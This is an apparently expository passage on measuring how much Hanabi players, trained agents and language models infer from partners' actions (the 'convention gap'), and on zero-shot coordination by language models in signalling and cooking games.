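Cross-play scores show whether two players' conventions fit together, but not how much either player infers from the other's actions, which researchers can measure more directly in Hanabi. If players act on more than the literal information in hints, the cards they play should fail less often than that information alone predicts. Fukushima and colleagues call the difference between the predicted and actual failure rates the convention gap.

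### Comparing failures with the literal odds

For each of *N* plays, they calculate $\hat p_i$, the probability that the card will fail given only the hints so far and the cards the player can see. They average these probabilities and subtract the share of plays that did fail:

$$\text{convention gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if play *i* failed and 0 if it succeeded. A positive gap means fewer cards failed than the literal odds predict.

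Suppose hints have told you that one of your cards is red or blue, and that it is a 2, 3, 4 or 5. You drew your other cards later and know nothing about them. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3. In your partner's hand and the discards, you can see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3. Eight unseen cards fit the hints: two blue 4s and one each of the red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 2 and blue 5. Only the red 2 and the blue 4s are playable, so the literal probability of failure is 5/8 (62.5%). If players made 100 plays at these odds and only ten failed, the gap between the literal probability and the actual failure rate would be 52.5 percentage points.

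Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games, whichever cards the player plays, under the three conditions that make the literal probability correct. The shuffle must be fair, the partner's choices must depend on the shuffle only through the game's response, and the player must use only the record of the game.

A partner who picks at random among the legal hints slightly breaks the condition on the partner's choices. Your partner has ten legal hints if your hand contains five colours and five ranks, but five if it contains two colours and three ranks. A particular hint that is legal for both hands is therefore twice as likely if you hold the second. In simulations, such partners produced gaps of 0.10 to 0.53 points, while partners who met all the conditions produced a gap of −0.01 points over about two million plays.

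If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices revealed something about the hidden cards. It does not prove that the two players share a convention, or that the player reasoned about the partner at all. For example, a simulated player that played the newest card touched by the latest hint had a gap of +15.5 points with a partner who tended to hint at playable cards.

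A gap of zero is also ambiguous, because a player who plays only cards that are certain to succeed will have a gap of zero no matter how informative the partner's hints are.

### People and rule-based programs

Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to three sets of two-player games:

- 425 games between people on a public Hanabi website, with 155 players;
- 2,040 games in which 228 people each played with one or more of three programs, recorded by Eger, Martens and Alfaro Cordoba for a 2017 experiment;
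- 4,900 simulated games among seven rule-based programs.

| Who played the cards | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) | Plays certain to succeed | Gap on other plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 | 42.1% | +45.2 |
| People, with programs | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 | 35.1% | +25.2 |
| Programs, with programs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 | 81.7% | −3.5 |

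Four of the seven programs played only cards that were certain to succeed, so their gap had to be zero. The negative figure comes mainly from one deliberately weak program, which played any card with at least a one-in-four chance of success.

In human pairs, people often passed over the card with the best literal odds. On those turns, that card would have failed 15.6% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the card they chose. How recently a hint had touched each card also helped predict which one they would play, even after allowing for the literal odds. People were evidently using more than those odds, but the data do not show whether they worked out their partner's reasons or followed a habit that their partner had adapted to.

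The same kind of inference failed when the partner was a program. When people in human pairs played a card that no hint had touched, the literal odds of failure were 68.5%, but only 22.3% of those plays failed. With a program as partner, the literal odds were 72.2%, and 84.3% failed. A plausible explanation is that people treated the program's choices as signals when they were not.

How much people gained from a partner's hints also depended on the program. The one called Outer gives any hint that adds information. Intentional chooses hints according to what it wants the person to do, and Full does the same but also reads the person's hints as instructions. People took similar literal risks with all three, but the results were very different:

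| Program | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) | Average score (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 2.9 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 12.1 |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 7.2 |

All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full, so the difference is not only due to who played with which program. Two participants made 53% of the human plays in this set, but giving every participant equal weight lowers the overall gap only from 16.4 to 14.6 points.

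The last column shows that the gap doesn't measure skill. Teams with Full had the largest gap but scored lower than teams with Intentional, because Full took risks of its own and 61% of its games ended in a third mistake.

The games between people show how much Hanabi players can infer with a shared system, which may be far more than most people infer. The website's players belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, and Fukushima and colleagues expect these players' gap to be near the upper end. They had learned in advance what many hints mean, unlike the participants in the laboratory experiments who neglected the link between actions and information.

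### Trained agents and indirect hints

Off-belief learning trains agents to read past actions almost literally at level 1 and to infer more at each higher level. Fukushima and colleagues played 1,000 self-play games with one trained model from each level:

| Level | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
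| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Higher-level agents play cards that look riskier based on literal information, but they fail less often than level-1 agents. Level-1 agents have a small positive gap because their partners choose hints that are useful, even though the agents learned to take hints literally.

Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. With a level-5 partner, the level-1 agent's average gap was only +0.1 points, but its plays of cards that no hint had touched failed 19.5 points more often than predicted. Small positive gaps on hinted cards offset this.

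Fukushima and Puphal compared these agents with the human pairs in more detail. People have a larger gap than the level-5 agents (26.2 points against 21.7), although the agents score much higher, averaging 24.16 against 18.52. In common situations, people's gaps are no closer to level 5 than to level 2. Most of the difference comes from a few rare situations in which a hint about one card leads the player to play another:

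| Situation | Level 5: share of plays | Level 5: gap | People: share of plays | People: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colour hint has just touched the card | 40.4% | +40.3 | 29.0% | +40.9 |
| A rank hint has just touched the card | 24.3% | +11.9 | 24.5% | +20.1 |
| A colour hint has just touched a different card | 0.28% | +13.7 | 2.64% | +61.3 |
| A rank hint has just touched a different card | 0.19% | +10.3 | 1.33% | +41.1 |

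The first row contains the agents' main convention, that a colour hint means "play this". It accounts for about three quarters of the level-5 gap, and people use it as successfully as the agents do.

The two lower rows show indirect hints. In the clearest case, the partner names the colour of one card and the player immediately plays another that no hint has touched. People did this 193 times. Under the literal odds, 69.6% of these cards would have failed, but only 5.7% did. This matches the "finesse", a move the community teaches, in which the partner hints at one card to get the player to play the card in another, prearranged position instead.

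Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to produce this move. Each level interprets a hint as if the level below had given it, so if no lower level uses a hint about one card to mean another, higher levels have no such use to build on. This is one interpretation, which they have not tested by training a different kind of agent.

People also start using conventions sooner. In the first five turns, their gap is 18.3 points, compared with 6.8 for level 5, as one would expect if they had learned a system before playing.

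Fukushima and Puphal checked their results on 1,858 other games that a separate team had collected from the same website. The overall gap was 27.6 points, and indirect hints again stood out. The results are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the first sample, but both samples come from the same community.

### Blocking conventions in trained agents

A large gap in some situation might suggest that the team's score depends on the convention used there. Fukushima and Puphal tested this by blocking conventions in the level-5 agents without changing the network. Whenever an agent was about to play a card in the chosen situation, the program removed that play from its options, and the agent took its next-best action. Because interrupting any common play lowers the score, they compared each result with random blocking at the same rate.

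A first test blocked plays made immediately after a colour hint touched the card. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, but the agents mostly made the same plays one turn later. When the agents could never play a card if hints had told them only its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points and the gap shrank to 3.5.

They then sorted plays into finer categories and blocked the eight that contributed most to the gap. The losses from blocking each one alone add up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84 points. When one convention is blocked, an agent can often pass on or act on the same information in another way, but this is much harder when several are blocked.

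The category that contributed most covered 12.6% of plays and had a gap of about 57 points. Blocking in this category lowered the score by 0.39, but random blocking at the same rate lowered it by 0.27, so at most a small part of the loss came from losing that particular convention. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to how much the team needs the convention.

The agents had no chance to retrain, and a team that could learn new conventions would probably lose less. Fukushima and Puphal also could not measure the value of indirect hints this way, because the agents almost never act on them.

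### Language models playing Hanabi turn by turn

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in teams of two to five, with copies of one model filling every seat. They used three kinds of prompt:

- Watson gives the model the current position and what hints have directly told each player.
- Sherlock adds a list of the colours and ranks each card could still be, some strategy advice, and an instruction to calculate probabilities before moving.
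- Mycroft removes the lists and other players' knowledge. The model writes down its own deductions, which it receives again on its next turn.

With partial scoring, the best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. Models that reason at length before answering mostly scored above 13, while the others scored below 10. The Sherlock prompt usually helped the models that reason at length and made all but one of the others worse.

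The model Grok-3-mini seemed to turn written lists of possibilities into beliefs only when the prompt asked it to. In ten runs of a single five-player deal, it averaged 14.5 points with a prompt from an earlier benchmark that contained such lists, 15.4 without the lists, and 16.1 with the lists and an instruction to calculate probabilities. This is thin evidence because it comes from one deal. With the Mycroft prompt, the strongest models could keep track of the game on their own, though not reliably.

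When Ramesh and colleagues paired two different language models, the pair reliably scored between what each model scored with a copy of itself. When two different agents trained by self-play are paired, they often score far worse than either does with its own copy. Language models may avoid this because they play mostly on literal information and so have few private conventions that could conflict.

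Fukushima and colleagues found more direct signs of literal play. They paired five language-model set-ups with their own version of the Full program. The program's gap ranged from 11.8 to 37.8 points, so it inferred a good deal about its cards from the models' hints. The models seldom took risks based on the program's hints. In 96% of GPT-5.4's plays, the card was certain to succeed, which left the model's gap close to zero. GPT-5.4-mini took more risks when it did not reason step by step, and 77% of its 56 uncertain plays failed, close to the 72% that the literal odds predicted.

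Each set-up had only 50 games, and most games ended at the 30-round limit. Models that avoid uncertain cards also provide little evidence of what they would infer if they had to choose among those cards.

### Language models in the cat-and-dog game

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used simpler games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* to find out where coordination breaks down. Most of their models were from the generation of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models chose each action during play in one set-up, and wrote a program for both roles in a single attempt in the other. The prompts told the models that their partner would be an independent agent and that they should aim for a high cross-play score.

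In the cat-and-dog game, where Alice can signal with a light or pay 5 points to let Bob see the pet, the light earns 10 if Bob reads it as she intended and loses 10 if he guesses the opposite. If *q* is the chance that he reads it correctly, signalling is worth

$$10q - 10(1 - q) = 20q - 10$$

Removing the barrier guarantees 5 points, so signalling is better only if *q* is above three quarters. With a stranger and no agreed code, Alice has no good reason to be that confident.

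Many of the models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that nothing favoured one code over the other but still chose "on means cat", partly to avoid the penalty for removing the barrier. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning of the light was "dog" and guessed wrong. It did not consider taking the safe half point.

Gemini used its code consistently and so did well with copies of itself. Most other models had no consistent code. Hayler and colleagues asked each model for the same move 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Ministral turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw. This is a pooling policy, so Bob learns nothing about the animal from the light. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the barrier when playing Alice. When playing Bob and seeing only the light, they took the safe half point.

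GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75% of the time. When told that its partner was an identical copy, it did so about 5% of the time and instead turned the light on for both animals. The instruction should have helped if the model had a stable idea of the natural code.

The wording of the game also affected play, although the payoffs stayed the same. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "on" and "off" with "red" and "blue", GPT models removed the barrier more often. When they translated the game into German, Qwen3-14B more often ended the game immediately for a single point.

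Models that wrote programs often relied on the order of words or symbols. Some matched the first animal, cat, with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which matched cat with "off". The animals' alphabetical order also depends on the language, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

Whether such an ordering helps can depend on the payoffs, as in the two-step card game that Foerster and colleagues used to test the Bayesian Action Decoder. In a modified version, two opposite codes both earn 10 points. The models independently paired the first action with card 1 and the last action with card 2, so their programs matched almost perfectly. In the original game, only the reverse code earns 10 every time. Some programs used the reverse code and others used the ordering, so cross-play scores fell.

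Greater reasoning ability did not reliably fix these problems. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast coordinated worse when they reasoned more, because they more often assumed a convention that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the barrier more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than the older GPT-5.2.

### Shared written principles

Independent designers cannot agree on a code for every game in advance, but they might agree on general advice about choosing one. Hayler and colleagues call such advice a coordination-friendly definition. In the version they wrote by hand, they tell the model to avoid a signalling convention if a different, equivalent one would work as well, and to avoid assigning roles that the players could equally well swap. The idea is close to Other-Play, except that the model has to recognise the equivalent alternatives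 itself.

They added the principles to the prompts of two models and tested them on nine tasks, with two copies of the same model as partners. Four of the tasks show both the benefit and the drawback:

| Task | Grok 4.1 Fast, without | With principles | GPT-5.2, without | With principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-and-dog game | −0.75 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Ten rounds of a similar signalling game | 95.8 | 50.0 | 82.7 | 50.0 |
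| Two-step card game, one best code | 7.38 | 8.22 | 8.92 | 7.64 |
| Two-step card game, two equally good codes | 7.80 | 7.78 | 7.88 | 7.20 |

Both models learned to remove the barrier every time in the cat-and-dog game. When different models played each other, they also consistently earned the safe 5 points.

In the ten-round game, the safe option earns 5 points per round. Without the principles, the models used the early rounds to settle on a code and then earned close to 10 points per round. With the principles, they took the safe option every time and never built a code, which Hayler and colleagues call under-coordination. They point out that off-belief learning would do the same.

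Reliability improved, though the bottom row does not show it. The share of games in which the two copies misread each other and earned nothing fell from 21% to 3% for Grok and from 20% to 13% for GPT-5.2. In the version with only one best code, the failure rate fell for Grok but rose from 10% to 18% for GPT-5.2. The code in this version is not arbitrary, so a model that avoids it gives up points needlessly.

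Across the nine tasks, the principles lowered the failure rate in six for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2. They helped models that wrote programs much less, narrowing the gap between self-play and cross-play in only two games. In one navigation task, two players must cross a fragile bridge one at a time, and in some pairs each player waited for the other to go first.

Hayler and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 repeatedly rewrite the principles, keeping the versions that most improved Grok's programs in two training games. The final version is about a third as long as the handwritten one and recommends "actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". Although the search used only programs, the final version also helped Grok more than the handwritten one did when Grok chose moves turn by turn. It brought modest gains when programs by different models played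 together, but no consistent gains when separate programs by the same model played together.

### Policies that newer models write and revise

Chirra and colleagues also asked models to write policies as programs, but let them test and revise their work. In each run, a model had up to two hours in a private workspace, where it could play its program against itself. It never saw programs from other runs, and the prompt was worded differently each time. The researchers told the models to aim for programs that worked well with independently written partners, and that the program with the best self-play score might not be the best choice.

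Overcooked V2 is a cooking game in which two players must work out who does what. In two of its six standard kitchens, they also have to settle on a convention during play. The table compares cross-play scores with those of the best earlier training method in each kitchen. GPT-5.6 Luna is one of the weaker models tested.

| Kitchen | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
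|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 112 | 85 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 62 | 110 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 46 | 82 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 83 | 105 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time convention, simple | 7 | 8 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time convention, wide | 23 | 4 | 177 | 218 |

Some programs switch conventions when a partner departs from one, predict what the partner will do, and signal which convention they will use. Programs written by different models also worked well together. The models' training data might have included descriptions of the standard kitchens, so Chirra and colleagues designed two new ones. In cross-play there, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 66 and 77, compared with 31 and 36 for agents trained by ordinary self-play.

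The models also did best in two other versions of Yōkai where earlier methods had failed. In one, players could no longer rely on a perfect record of the cards they had seen. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 6.9 in cross-play on this version, while the earlier methods tested on it scored close to zero and 25 games between people averaged 5.7.

The goal in the instructions also affected the results. When Chirra and colleagues asked models only to maximise the self-play score in Overcooked V2, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher in self-play, but their scores fell further when the programs were paired with independent partners.

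In Hanabi, the programs were weaker than trained networks. Chirra and colleagues also ran a version in which the models received the beginner's section of the conventions that experienced players publish:

| Author of the program | Cross-play | Cross-play, with written conventions | With bots trained on human games | With those bots, with written conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.74 | 18.26 | 15.53 | 16.92 |
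| Claude Opus 5 | 19.35 | 19.09 | 18.60 | 17.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.43 | 21.11 | 17.02 | 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 20.80 | 19.34 | 18.17 |

The best trained agents score 24.43 in cross-play. The written conventions greatly improved play with Will-Hanabi but had little consistent effect with bots that learned from human games. The conventions also enabled the programs to use the finesse, an indirect hint that off-belief agents almost never act on.

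The models were better at recalling the conventions than applying them. They earned 83% to 89% of the points on questions about the rules, but only 42% to 75% on questions that required applying them to a position, such as interpreting a partner's hint.

### Why the language-model results differ

Chirra and colleagues used newer models than Hayler and colleagues did, and model ability clearly mattered in Chirra and colleagues' experiments. In Yōkai with nine cards and perfect memory, GPT-5.6 Luna's programs scored 0.7 in cross-play, while GPT-6 Astra's scored 7.3. But newer models are not always better at avoiding private codes. GPT-5.6 Sol signalled more often than GPT-5.2 in the cat-and-dog game, even though its programs beat all the earlier methods in Overcooked V2.

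Another difference is whether the models could revise their programs. Hayler and colleagues' models wrote each program in one pass, while Chirra and colleagues found that repeated testing and revision seem to be essential for consistently high cross-play. Self-play cannot reveal that a signalling code is arbitrary, so some models also tested their programs in other ways. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, wrote partners that played differently and tested its programs against them.

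The games also give players different amounts of evidence. In the cat-and-dog game, Bob sees only one signal before acting, so he cannot find out what code Alice uses. In Overcooked V2, the players watch each other for a whole episode and can correct a wrong guess. Hayler and colleagues' ten-round signalling game supports this explanation, because the same two models that often failed in a single round built successful codes over ten rounds. Chirra and colleagues did not run the cat-and-dog game, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the models, the revision or the games.

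The Hanabi figures are not directly comparable. Ramesh and colleagues used partial scoring to test older models that chose every move themselves. Chirra and colleagues' programs scored up to 21.93 in self-play under strict scoring, which is harsher.

Chirra and colleagues think the programs still fall short of trained networks because what a player should believe in Hanabi depends on a long history of hints, plays and discards. A program needs explicit rules for how each of these changes the belief, whereas a recurrent network can learn this from billions of moves. Networks they trained to stay close to the moves of GPT-6 Astra's programs scored about three points more in cross-play than the programs alone, which fits this explanation.
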